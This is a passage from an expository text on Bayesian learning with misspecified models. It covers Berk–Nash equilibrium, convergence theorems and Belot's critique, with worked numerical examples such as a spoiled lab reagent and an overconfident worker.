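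So the worker comes to blame herself, although the other explanation fits just as well. A different smooth prior that is positive everywhere would not change this. Jin interprets the result as a form of Occam's razor, since zero ability requires one coincidence and the cancelling explanation requires two. That describes the mathematics fairly, but it gives the worker no reason to think the simpler explanation is true. The effect is also slow, since a hundred times as many observations make the odds only about ten times as large, whereas a real difference in fit makes them grow exponentially.

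### Changing sources, dependent data and larger models

Berk's theorem assumes that the source of the signals never changes. Fudenberg and colleagues assume nothing about the source and prove a bound that holds for every possible sequence of signals. Their result requires finitely many kinds of signal and a prior that puts at least a certain minimum weight near each parameter value in its support. For any positive tolerance, the posterior then concentrates exponentially fast on the parameter values whose divergence from the frequencies observed so far is within that tolerance of the smallest divergence.

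This makes it possible to follow a learner whose source drifts. Suppose the archaeologist's pot is Italian and the reagent is good for the first 100 tests, which produce 30 positives. She rightly favors Italy, at odds of about 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1. Then the reagent spoils, and 55% of tests come back positive. After 400 more tests she has seen 250 positives in 500 and is back at even odds. Those odds come from averaging a good test with a useless one, although they look like honest uncertainty. About 54 more tests bring her to 100 to 1 for Britain.

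The word "within" in the bound is necessary, as an example from Fudenberg and colleagues shows. Signals strictly alternate, starting with "a", and the only allowed shares of "a" are 1/4 and 3/4. After any odd number of signals there is one extra "a", so 3/4 has the smallest divergence. But with an even prior, the odds in its favor are 3 to 1 after one signal and still 3 to 1 after a million and one, because the gap in divergence shrinks in proportion as the number of signals grows. For independent draws from a fixed source, their result also adds a rate to Berk's theorem, since the chance that a noticeable amount of probability remains away from the best-fitting values falls exponentially with the number of signals.

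The signals need not be independent either. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) lets each observation depend on all the earlier ones and replaces the divergence per signal with a long-run rate, the limit of the average log-likelihood lost per observation. If that limit exists for each hypothesis, and the prior doesn't put too much weight on hypotheses whose averages converge very slowly, the posterior density of a hypothesis still decays at its own divergence rate minus the smallest rate available. Shalizi could not guarantee this result through conditions on the prior alone, because the weight the prior can put on the slowly converging hypotheses depends on the process that generates the data.

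Shalizi gives the example of a source that emits 1s in blocks of even length, separated by runs of 0s of any length. The learner considers every rule that forecasts the next symbol from some fixed number of previous ones. All of these rules are wrong, because a long enough block of 1s hides whether the current position is odd or even, but rules with longer memories can get arbitrarily close to the truth. No single rule is best, so the belief moves away from each memory length in turn and never settles, while the forecasts become as good as possible. The forecasts improve this much because the smallest divergence rate limits the long-run forecast error, and here that rate is zero. In the running example the rate is 0.050, so the archaeologist's forecast of "a" can be off by up to 0.22, and it is actually off by 0.15.

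For models with infinitely many dimensions, such as all smooth curves that might relate two quantities, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that the posterior still gathers near the best-fitting distribution if the prior gives enough weight to its neighbourhood and the model is not too complex. Some further condition, such as this limit on complexity, is needed because prior weight near the best-fitting distribution is not sufficient by itself, as Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show with examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*.

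*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, by Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), shows that in models with finitely many dimensions, under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution as it narrows. This distribution is centred near the best-fitting value, but its width is generally wrong. Suppose a learner estimates the mean of some measurements and is sure that their standard deviation is 1, when it is really 2. Her estimate converges to the correct mean, but her 95% intervals are only half as wide as they should be and contain that mean about 67% of the time. If the real standard deviation were one half, they would contain it more than 99.9% of the time. More data would shorten the intervals in both cases without changing either percentage. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, by Jewson (2026), explains more generally that the influence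 of the prior fades as the sample grows, but more data generally can't repair a wrong likelihood.

### What a best-fitting value is good for

That learner got the mean right despite being wrong about the spread, and this kind of luck is fairly common. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 paper shows that someone estimating an unknown curve can still recover it after wrongly assuming that the errors around it are normally distributed. For the archaeologist, however, the best-fitting origin for an Italian pot was Britain. KL divergence measures how well a value reproduces the distribution of the signals. Whether that value is also right about the pot depends on how the signal model links origin to test results, and her model had that link wrong.

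The best-fitting value may not be the one numerically closest to the truth. Suppose that 3% of a factory's parts are defective and that an inspector allows only two possibilities, one defect in a million or 30%. The divergences are 0.280 for one in a million and 0.247 for 30%, so he will become certain that 30% of the parts are defective. If his low value had been one in ten thousand instead, its divergence would have been 0.142 and he would have settled on that. The two low values give practically the same forecast, but their divergences differ greatly because the logarithm heavily penalizes assigning almost no probability to something that happens. Jewson describes the same problem in continuous models, where slightly changing the tails of the assumed distribution, or removing one outlier, can greatly change the inferences.

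The penalty makes sense for a gambler who could lose everything by betting against a rare event, but less sense for a manager who wants a defect rate close to the real one. If the inspector measured error by the squared difference between the forecast and the true rate, the error for a forecast of 30% would be about 80 times the error for one in a million. Jewson cites a proof by Wenxin Jiang and Martin Tanner that when a standard model for sorting cases into two classes is wrong, updating on the number of misclassified cases can give better predictions than updating on the likelihood.

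Sometimes the belief settles on a value that is wrong for every case it is meant to describe. Fudenberg and colleagues show that for someone who assumes repeated attempts at a task all have the same independent chance of success, the best-fitting value is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Suppose an old engine starts on the first try half the time and, when that fails, starts on the second try one time in ten. An owner who makes up to two tries each morning will average 0.55 successes in 1.5 tries, so she will become certain that every try has a 37% chance. That is too low for the first try and much too high for the second. If the second try is worth the strain on the battery only when its chance is above 20%, she will keep making it whenever the first one fails, and those extra tries supply part of the data behind her 37% estimate.

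## When the learner's choices affect the data

Unlike the archaeologist's test results, the engine owner's results depend on her beliefs, because she makes a second try only when she thinks it's worthwhile. If she stopped after one try each morning, the best-fitting chance of success would be 50% instead of 37%. Her belief about the chance of success therefore affects which value fits best, by changing how many tries she makes.

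With her threshold of 20%, her belief and her habit reinforce each other. But suppose a second try is worthwhile only if her estimate is above 40%. Making second tries then lowers her estimate until she stops, and stopping raises it until she starts again. In the long run she makes a second try after two thirds of her failures, which keeps her estimate at 40%.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the steady state of this kind of learning. For a single learner, write σ(a) for the share of periods in which she takes action a, and D(θ, a) for the KL divergence of θ from the truth when she takes that action. The shares σ form a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

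- Every action with a positive share gives the highest expected payoff for the current period under that belief.
- The belief gives probability only to values of θ that minimise Σ σ(a) · D(θ, a), the divergence averaged over the actions she takes.

Nash equilibrium, the standard steady state in game theory, has the same first condition but requires correct beliefs in place of the second. Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk–Nash equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many actions and outcomes and the model meets some mild conditions. To find one:

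1. For each action, work out the best-fitting value if the learner took only that action.
2. Find the action that looks best to someone who believes that value. If it is the action you started with, you have an equilibrium. (If several values tie, any belief spread over them will do.)
3. If no single action passes, look for a belief under which two or more actions look equally good, and solve for the shares that make that belief the best-fitting one.
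4. Compute the divergence that remains. If it is zero, the data will look just as the learner expects, however wrong her belief is.

### The overconfident worker

In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo apply the definition to a worker who overrates her own ability, an example they take from Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack. Her average output is (α* + a)θ*, where α* is her ability, a is her effort and θ* is the return to effort. She is certain that her ability is α, which is higher than α*, and she learns only about the return. If output varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared error in her forecast:

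D(θ, a) = ½ · [(α + a)θ − (α* + a)θ*]²

At any fixed effort she can make this zero by believing

θ = θ* · (α* + a) / (α + a)

which is below θ* because α is above α*. She blames the return to effort for output that her ability failed to produce. For the other condition, let effort cost her c(a). She raises her effort until the marginal cost c′(a) equals the return she believes in, so the equilibrium effort solves

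c′(a) = θ* · (α* + a) / (α + a)

Suppose her ability is 2 but she thinks it is 4, the true return is 3, and effort costs a²/2, so that c′(a) = a. She starts out believing the correct return and chooses an effort of 3. She expects an output of 21 and gets 15. Since she never doubts that her ability is 4, she concludes that the return is 15/7, or about 2.14, and cuts her effort to the same number. Output falls to 12.4, which lowers her estimate to 2.02. If she holds each effort long enough for her belief to settle, effort and estimate both approach 2. Output minus the cost of effort then approaches 10, whereas it would have stayed at 10.5 if she had kept her original belief about the return.

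At an effort of 2 she expects an output of (4 + 2) · 2 = 12 and produces (2 + 2) · 3 = 12. The spread also matches her expectations, so she could not detect her mistake from these data without varying her effort. If she alternated between 1 and 3, her output would average 9 and 15, and no single return would fit both averages with an ability of 4. Using the best-fitting return, 2.03, she would expect 10.1 and 14.2. After ten days at each level, the low-effort average would be about 3.6 standard errors below what she expected. But once she is certain of the return, she has no reason under her model to experiment.

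A learner who is open-minded about her ability can still end up with wrong beliefs. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study learners who are unsure of both quantities and whose model is correct. One is an advertiser whose sales equal a baseline, plus the amount of advertising times its return, plus noise. She can separate the baseline from the return only if her advertising varies, but she sets it according to her current estimate of the return. As that estimate settles, her advertising varies less and gives her less information, so both change even less, and the total information about the return stays finite. For almost every true baseline and return, her estimate of the return converges to a wrong value.

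Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 such advertisers, who all started with the same prior, centred on the truth. After 5,000 periods, 56% overestimated their baseline and 44% underestimated it. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji and colleagues show that learners who plan ahead and value experiments for the information they provide still fail to learn the return if they discount the future at all. Outside data or compulsory experiments could change the result.

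These advertisers are still better off than the dogmatic worker in one way. Their posterior for the return stays spread out around the wrong estimate, whereas the worker's narrows to a point.

### The monopolist who can't settle on a price

Esponda and Pouzo's other example is a monopolist with no costs who can charge 2 or 10. He sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 on average and the high price 20. He assumes that average sales are α − β · price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true averages fit α = 42 and β = 4, both outside the ranges he allows.

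Neither price is an equilibrium. If he always charges 2, the best-fitting values are α = 40 and β = 3, which predict sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so he switches. If he always charges 10, several pairs of values match his sales exactly, but all of them predict revenue of at least 53 at the low price, so he switches back.

He can keep using both prices only if they look equally profitable, which requires 2(α − 2β) = 10(α − 10β), or α = 12β. Because the low price dominates the data, the best-fitting α is its upper limit, 40, so β must be 10/3. He then expects the following.

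| price | average sales | sales he expects | average takings | takings he expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 33⅓ | 68 | 66⅔ |
| 10 | 2 | 6⅔ | 20 | 66⅔ |

The remaining task is to find the shares of the two prices that make 10/3 the best-fitting slope. A change in β changes predicted sales in proportion to the price, so the best fit weights each error in sales by the price. Price times the error in sales is the error in takings, so predicted takings are correct on average at the best-fitting β. Each low-price period brings in 1⅓ more than he expects, and each high-price period brings in 46⅔ less, an error 35 times as large. The errors balance if he charges the low price 35 times for every time he charges the high one, so the equilibrium share of the high price is 1/36.

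The seller never deliberately randomises his price. While he charges 2, revenue slightly exceeds his forecast, and his believed demand curve flattens until 10 looks like the better price. One bad period at 10 makes the curve steeper again, and it takes about 35 periods at the low price to reverse that change.

His data would look implausible to anyone who sorted them by price. If sales vary with a standard deviation of 1, as he assumes, sales in every period at the high price fall almost five standard deviations short of his forecast. The divergence at equilibrium is 0.52 per period, about ten times the figure for the archaeologist's spoiled test. But his total takings match his forecast exactly, so checking only the accounts would reveal nothing wrong. The engine owner's overall success rate also fits her model, and only a comparison of first and second tries would reveal the error.

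The size of the misfit is also a poor guide to how much the learner loses. The monopolist earns an average of 66⅔ per period when he could earn 68, a loss of 2%. The worker, whose data fit perfectly, loses nearly 5%.

### When actions and beliefs converge

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learner settles on a single action, that action must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Nearly all her data eventually come from that action, so her belief concentrates on the parameter values that best fit those data, much as in Berk's theorem. Since the monopolist has no single-price equilibrium, his price can never settle. The economist Yaw Nyarko had already found this kind of cycling in 1991.

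However, actions can keep changing even when a single-action equilibrium exists. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) describes a seller who can charge any whole number from 3 to 7. The most that buyers will pay is spread evenly between 3 and 7, but he thinks the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the buyers accept, while his two theories predict 3/8 and 5/8. The theories fit equally badly, so his belief drifts at random between them. The price of 5 is best under the higher range and is the only equilibrium, but eventually a run of refusals convinces him of the lower range, and he switches to 4, which is best under that range. At 4, three quarters of buyers accept, exactly as the higher range predicts, so he returns to 5 and the cycle repeats.

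To rule this out, Fudenberg and colleagues require an action to be the only best choice under every belief over its best-fitting values. With finitely many actions, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a strong kind of stability, in which learners settle on the action with probability as near to 1 as desired if their starting beliefs are close enough to those values. The result holds however much the learners care about the future.

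More than one action can pass this test, and which one the learner settles on may depend on luck. In another of their examples, a seller chooses low or high output, and a rival who sees the choice produces a lot two thirds of the time after low output and one third of the time after high output. The seller wrongly thinks the rival chooses without seeing his output. If he produces little, he sees the rival usually produce a lot and concludes that producing more himself would flood the market. If he produces a lot, he sees the rival usually produce little and carries on. In both cases his forecast of the rival's output is exactly right. High output earns him 2.33 per period and low output 1.83, but he has some chance of getting stuck with either, whatever his prior, as long as it includes all the possibilities he considers.

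When actions keep changing, the share of time spent on each may still converge. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, track these shares, and their method can be used to show that the monopolist's share of high-price periods converges to 1/36 with probability 1. They also give examples in which even the shares never converge. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves that with only two actions the shares always converge to an equilibrium, under fairly mild conditions. Patience can make behaviour less stable, because a forward-looking learner with a wrong model may keep seeing a benefit in experimenting after a short-sighted one would have stopped.

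Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack proved that the overconfident worker's belief converges when there is only one equilibrium. In *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021) extend this result to a wider class of problems. They also find that a tiny error in the model can have extreme effects if the learner gathers less information as she becomes more certain.

In one application, a person pays for feedback on her own ability. Suppose the chance of good news is aθ + β, where a is how much she invests in feedback, θ is her ability and β is the part of the chance that doesn't depend on ability. Her ability is 0.2, but she thinks it could also be 0.6. The true β is 0.11, but she is certain it is 0.10. If she invests 0.5, the true chance of good news is 0.21. Given her belief about β, she would expect a chance of 0.20 if her ability were 0.2 and 0.40 if it were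 0.6, so the evidence favours 0.2, the correct value.

But as she becomes surer of the truth, she invests less. At an investment of 0.02 the chance of good news is 0.114, while the predicted chance is 0.104 for low ability and 0.112 for high ability. High ability now fits better, so her belief moves away from the truth. Her belief can settle on high ability, because she again invests almost nothing when she is nearly certain of it, and high ability still fits better. A smaller error in β would only lower the investment at which this starts to happen. Frick and colleagues show that in such cases the belief ends up at the highest ability the person considers possible, regardless of her true ability. By then the actual chance of good news is 0.11 and the predicted chance is 0.10, so she would need about 8,000 pieces of feedback before the excess of good news reached three standard deviations.

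## What the convergence theorems guarantee

None of these failures contradicts the theorems that people usually cite in defence of Bayesian learning. Belot (2013) recounts in *Bayesian Orgulity* how defenders have used these theorems to answer the objection that a prior is merely subjective. They argue that whatever the learner believes at the start, enough data will almost surely lead her to the truth. *Almost surely* means with probability one under a particular distribution, and for most of these theorems that distribution is the learner's own.

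### Savage and Doob on learning the truth

Leonard Savage gave a well-known version of the claim in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His learner has a finite list of hypotheses and gives each a positive prior probability. The observations are independent given the true hypothesis, and each hypothesis gives them a different distribution. For any chosen level below 1, the chance that her probability for the true hypothesis exceeds that level approaches 1 as observations accumulate. If the archaeologist's test really is right 70% of the time, she has a 77% chance of reaching odds of at least 100 to 1 for the right origin after 20 tests, and a 99% chance after 50.

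Savage's result holds whichever hypothesis on the archaeologist's list is true. It doesn't cover a pot tested with a spoiled reagent, because the list doesn't include the hypothesis that the reagent is spoiled.

Joseph Doob had proved a more general theorem in 1949 that also covers continuous parameters. As Liang states it, the main condition is identifiability, meaning that no two parameter values give the signals the same distribution. The theorem then guarantees convergence for a set of parameter values with prior probability 1. If the true value is in this set and generates the signals as the model assumes, the posterior almost surely concentrates around it.

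In Belot's example of what identifiability excludes, tosses can show whether a coin favours heads or tails by two to one, but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The archaeologist's model is identifiable because her table gives 0.7 for one origin and 0.3 for the other. But identifiability is a property of the table, which may not match the laboratory. With the spoiled reagent, the real results can't identify the origin, but the model still satisfies Doob's condition.

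The values outside Doob's set have a total prior probability of zero, but there may be many of them. Liang points out that if a learner starts out certain that a parameter is 0, the theorem holds trivially, because every other value falls outside the set. The same is true for an archaeologist who starts out certain that every pot is Italian.

Esponda and Pouzo explain these limits through the proof. Before each signal, the learner's probability for A equals the average value she expects it to have afterwards. From even odds, for instance, she expects to move to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chance, which averages 0.5. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and a martingale that stays within fixed bounds, as a probability must, almost surely converges. But the averaging uses her own forecasts. With the spoiled reagent, the true average after one test is 0.55 · 0.7 + 0.45 · 0.3 = 0.52.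 If the results are fair coin flips, her belief never settles, an outcome to which she gave probability zero before the first test.

### Merging of opinions and calibration

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) compared two learners who watch the same signals and agree about which events have probability zero, though they may disagree about everything else. As the signals accumulate, the largest difference between the learners' probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. This includes complicated events, such as more than half of all remaining tests coming out positive. The convergence has probability one under either learner's beliefs, because they agree about which events have probability zero.

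The archaeologist and the colleague who gave Britain a one-in-a-million chance meet this condition. But if the results are fair coin flips, their probabilities never merge. Whenever positives outnumber negatives by eight, she gives Britain about 99.9% and he gives it about 0.1%, and fair flips produce that lead infinitely often. The theorem still holds, because both of them gave such sequences probability zero.

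The result becomes a guarantee about the truth if the true source replaces one of the learners. The other learner must then give positive probability to every event that has a positive true chance. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, stress that convergence results apply only if the prior's assumptions hold in the given case, and that no prior can include every possible truth, "not in practice, and not even in theory." The archaeologist fails the condition completely because she gives probability zero to a long-run share of 0.55, which has a true chance of one.

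Even an open-minded learner who spreads her prior uniformly over all frequencies from 0 to 1 fails the condition, because she gives probability zero to a frequency of exactly 0.55. If the true frequency is 0.55, her forecast for the next test still converges to it, but her probabilities for some events in the infinite future never approach the true chances.

Philip Dawid's theorem, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), concerns forecasts directly. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, the events she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Dawid assumes that she derives all her forecasts from one probability distribution over whole sequences of results and sees each result before making the next forecast. The theorem covers any infinite set of occasions chosen by a rule that uses only earlier results, such as all the days on which she puts the chance of snow above one half. On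 those occasions, the gap between her average forecast and the actual frequency tends to zero, with probability one under her own distribution. This is because, under that distribution, each forecast error averages zero given everything she has seen, so the errors average out in the long run.

This theorem assumes nothing about how the data are generated, so it guarantees calibration only under the forecaster's own probabilities. The archaeologist meets all of its conditions, so before the first test she is certain that her forecasts will match the frequency of positives in the long run. With the spoiled reagent, the gap between the forecast of 0.7 and the actual frequency of 0.55 never closes. Her prior is also wrong about finite samples, since it assigns a probability of about 1 in 10²³ to getting between 450 and 550 positives in the first 1,000 tests, and the spoiled reagent produces such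 a count about half the time.

The theorems of Doob, Blackwell and Dubins, and Dawid therefore share a weakness. Each can fail in cases to which the learner gives probability zero, and her prior and signal model determine which cases those are. If her prior is narrower, she still gives the guarantee probability one, but it covers fewer of the things that might happen.

### Schwartz's theorem

Lorraine Schwartz (1965) proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior almost surely concentrates around the true distribution of the data. Here "almost surely" means with probability one under the true distribution, so the result holds however improbable the learner would have thought the data beforehand. Esponda and Pouzo give two conditions. First, for every positive KL divergence, however small, the prior must give positive probability to the set of distributions within that divergence of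 the true one. Second, there must be statistical tests that separate the true distribution from the alternatives, with error rates that shrink to zero uniformly as data accumulate.

The archaeologist fails the first condition by a margin that anyone who knows about the reagent can compute. Her closest value, A, has a divergence of 0.050 from the spoiled source, so she gives no probability to anything within, say, 0.04. The learner with an even prior over all frequencies puts about 14% of it within a divergence of only 0.01, and some of it within any smaller distance. (When each signal has infinitely many possible values, even a prior with very large support can fail this condition and mislead the learner.)

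A learner can't confirm that she meets Schwartz's first condition, because it depends on the distribution she is trying to find. She can still apply it hypothetically by listing the distributions that might be producing her data and checking whether her prior gives some weight near each one.

Even when both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the archaeologist learns the distribution of the signals. If the laboratory has swapped its labels, the archaeologist will still name the wrong origin.

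### Belot's charge of immodesty

The archaeologist could have avoided her mistake by allowing for a spoiled reagent, but Belot describes a problem in which no choice of prior avoids failure. A learner sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats one finite block forever. She succeeds if her probability for "periodic" eventually stays at or above one half when the sequence is periodic, and eventually stays below one half when it isn't.

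Any finite run of digits could begin either a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one. Belot therefore calls a prior *open-minded* if, whatever digits have appeared so far, some continuation would bring the probability of "periodic" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. One such prior puts half its weight on fair coin flips and half on a list of all the periodic sequences. Of that second half, nine tenths goes to the first sequence on the list (all 0s, say), nine tenths of the remainder to the next, and so on.

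Someone choosing the digits could make this learner keep changing her mind forever. Ten 0s raise her odds for "periodic" to about 1,000 to 1. If each new digit then contradicts the most probable remaining periodic sequence, it cuts the weight on periodic sequences at least tenfold but only halves the weight on coin flips, so five such digits are enough to bring the probability of "periodic" below one half. Following any remaining periodic sequence for long enough raises that probability again, and the cycle can repeat.

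Every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, and for any finite string of digits, at least one of those sequences begins with it. A different prior can succeed on some of these sequences, but it will fail on others. Belot shows that for open-minded priors, failure is also *typical* in a topological sense, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns adding a finite block of digits to a growing sequence. A property is typical if the second player can force the finished sequence to have it, whatever the first player adds. The second player can force failure by adding, on every turn, a block that pushes the learner's probability above one half and then below it.

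Each prior assigns a total probability of zero to the cases in which it fails to converge to the truth. A person might choose a prior as the best available and still think that it could fail. Belot objects that Bayesianism treats this modest view as incoherent and so makes a kind of arrogance "rationally mandatory."

Belot considers two replies a Bayesian might make. The first is to dismiss the failures as sceptical fantasies, like the possibility that all experience is a dream. But in this problem the digits eventually rule out each false sequence, so the failures aren't beyond the reach of evidence in that way. The second is to forbid open-minded priors. Here Belot imagines digits that record, second by second, which of two points on the moon Hyperion is closer to the centre of Saturn. If Hyperion's motion is probably chaotic but might be periodic, it would be odd for rationality to require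 that some finite record settle the question for good.

Forbidding these priors wouldn't remove the problem, because every Bayesian forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences. The second player can add a 1 whenever the forecast for 1 is below one half and a 0 otherwise, and continue until the average errors are large.

### Is "typical" failure relevant?

Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, object that Belot's topological standard defeats itself because it requires extreme beliefs about long-run frequencies. In the same game, the second player can add 1s until they make up more than 99% of the sequence, and then 0s until the 1s fall below 1%. By making these limits stricter on every turn, that player keeps the frequency from settling. A learner who expected topologically typical sequences would therefore have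 to be sure that the frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses would swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever.

That is a good reason not to treat topological typicality as a guide to what will probably happen. Belot's failures also differ from the archaeologist's, because sequences in which the share of positives settles at 0.55 are topologically atypical. By this standard her failure is negligible, but it matters because reagents do spoil.

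Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that the conditions Cisewski and colleagues attribute to Belot are too strong. Belot's complaint requires only that a rational person may have some doubt about her eventual success, not that she must expect typical sequences. The convergence theorems rule out such doubt. The objection about frequencies does not defeat this version of the complaint.

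Whether convergence to the truth is typical depends on the question. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problems in which it is typical, but also shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it is atypical. One easy question is whether a 1 will ever appear in an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Any prior that gives positive probability to every finite run of digits converges to the right answer on every sequence except possibly the sequence of all 0s.

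### Finite data, finite additivity and imprecise probabilities

Simon Huttegger thinks that the theorems need careful interpretation but that looking at finite samples largely answers the worry. His *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) considers convergence in the context of learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. At any finite stage, a Bayesian can admit that she might be wrong. The archaeologist, for example, puts the chance that the evidence will favour the wrong origin after 20 tests at 1.7%. But she still uses her own prior to calculate that risk, and such finite-sample probabilities can be badly wrong too, as when she gave a probability of 1 in 10²³ to a count that was actually about as likely as not.

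Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, instead questions one of the theorems' premises, countable additivity. Under this rule, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians require this only for finite lists. Elga argues that Belot's charge has no force against them, because they can count even extreme humility as rational.

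For example, a learner might think that a machine is equally likely to print 0s forever or to print a 1 at some point, with every position for the 1 equally likely. Because there are infinitely many positions, each has probability zero, although together they have probability one half. However many 0s she sees, she has ruled out only finitely many positions, whose total probability is zero, so her probability that the machine will print 0s forever stays at one half. If it prints 0s forever, she will never become confident that it will, and she knows this from the start.

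According to *Deceptive Credences* (2020), the modest probabilities proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart support convergence to certainty in a *false* hypothesis. Suppose, for example, that one machine picks the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with chances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while another picks every whole number with equal chance. The learner thinks each machine is equally likely to be in use, and then sees the number picked. Whatever the number is, it had a positive chance under the first machine and zero under the second, so she becomes certain of the first. She can foresee this before she looks, while she still thinks the two machines are equally likely.

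Nor would finite additivity help the archaeologist. Her 1 in 10²³ involves only 1,000 tests, so dropping countable additivity leaves it unchanged.

Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against Bayesians with exact probabilities but argues that it doesn't extend neatly to imprecise Bayesians, whose beliefs are represented by a set of probability distributions. He counts this in favour of imprecise probabilities. For example, suppose the archaeologist's set contains one distribution based on her table and another in which 55% of tests are positive on any clay. The first gives probability zero to the table's forecasts being miscalibrated and the second gives it probability one, so she is not certain that the forecasts will be well calibrated.

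But this works only because someone thought to include the spoiled reagent. If the distributions in her set all used the table and differed only in the odds they assigned to Britain, they would all assign probability zero to miscalibration.

### Whether self-assurance is irrational

A coherent learner must expect her own forecasts to be neither too high nor too low on average, given what she knows. If the archaeologist expects 55% of tests to come out positive, for example, she should forecast 0.55, not 0.7.

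But nobody else has to share that expectation. The learner with an even prior over all frequencies is also certain in advance that she will be calibrated. When 55% of tests are positive, she is right and the archaeologist is wrong. Belot complains that Bayesian learners are as confident of succeeding on nearly hopeless problems as on easy ones. Their certainty is therefore no evidence that they will succeed.

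A scientist can use Bayes' rule without this certainty. Gelman and Shalizi recommend that, after computing the posterior, she simulate data from the fitted model and check whether they resemble the real data. Belot's charge therefore counts against Bayesian updating as a complete account of rational belief, but much less against someone who uses Bayes' rule within a model and is prepared to reject that model on other grounds.

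## Testing whether the data still fit the model

Comparing real data with simulated data requires a measure of how badly they match. If that measure is the probability of the exact sequence of signals under the model, a tiny value doesn't mean that anything is wrong, because this probability shrinks with every signal even when the model is right.

### Improbable sequences and implausible counts

Suppose the pot is British and the probabilities in the table are correct. After 100 tests, any particular sequence with 70 positives and 30 negatives has a probability of 0.7⁷⁰ · 0.3³⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. A sequence of 100 positives has a probability of 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is a hundred billion times as large. No other sequence of 100 results is as probable. If we measured fit by sequence probability, 100 straight positives would therefore be the best possible fit to a British pot.

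That run is implausible because of its number of positives. Only one sequence has 100 positives, while about 3 × 10²⁵ sequences have exactly 70. Those sequences together have a probability of about 9%, and all the sequences with 61 to 79 positives together have 96%. Information theorists call a sequence *typical* if its frequencies are close to the ones the model predicts. In a long run of signals, the typical sequences together have nearly all the probability, although each one is extremely improbable.

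The probability of an untypical frequency falls exponentially with the number of signals. If A is true and f is any share below 0.7, then

P(share of "a" is f or less after t signals) ≤ e^(−t·D)

where D is the KL divergence of A from a source that emits "a" with frequency f. For a share of 0.55, D is 0.050. The bound is therefore about 1 in 150 after 100 signals, and the exact probability is about 1 in 900. After 1,000 signals the bound is 2 × 10⁻²², and the exact probability is about 10⁻²³. So a good check looks at a feature of the whole data set, such as the count, and asks how often the model would produce a value that extreme.

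### Simulating what the model predicts

The usual procedure has three steps.

1. Choose a *statistic*, meaning a number computed from the data, such as the count of "a" signals.
2. Draw a parameter value, use the signal model to simulate a data set of the same size, and compute the statistic for it. Repeat this many times.
3. See where the observed value falls among the simulated ones. The share of simulated values at least as extreme as the observed one is the check's *p-value*.

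The parameter values in the second step can come from the prior, which gives a *prior predictive check*, or from the posterior, which gives a *posterior predictive check*. George Box advocated the prior check in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), and Rubin formally defined the posterior check in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984). *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) explains the difference by imagining that someone repeats the experiment tomorrow. In the posterior check, the archaeologist tests the same pot again, whereas in the prior check she tests a new pot whose origin is drawn from her prior.

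Now suppose she has 550 positives in 1,000 tests. With an even prior, half of the prior predictive simulations give counts near 700 and the other half near 300. The observed count lies between the two groups, so the p-value depends on which counts she treats as extreme. About half of the simulated counts are 550 or higher, so a simple tail area gives a p-value of 0.5 and nothing seems wrong. It is better to treat a count as extreme if the model makes it no more probable than the observed one. The extreme counts are then those from 450 to 550 and those at the far ends of the range, and the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻²³.

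When she runs the posterior predictive check, she is already practically certain of A, so every simulation uses the 0.7 row of the table. A thousand simulated counts would run from roughly 650 to 750, with none near 550. The exact p-value is about 10⁻²³. A thousand simulations can't measure a number that small, but they are enough to show that the data don't fit the model.

The prior and posterior predictive checks disagree when the prior is bad but the signal model is good. If the test works and a British pot gives 700 positives, the colleague who gave Britain a one-in-a-million chance gets a prior predictive p-value of about one in a million, because he thought such a pot so unlikely. His posterior predictive check shows nothing unusual.

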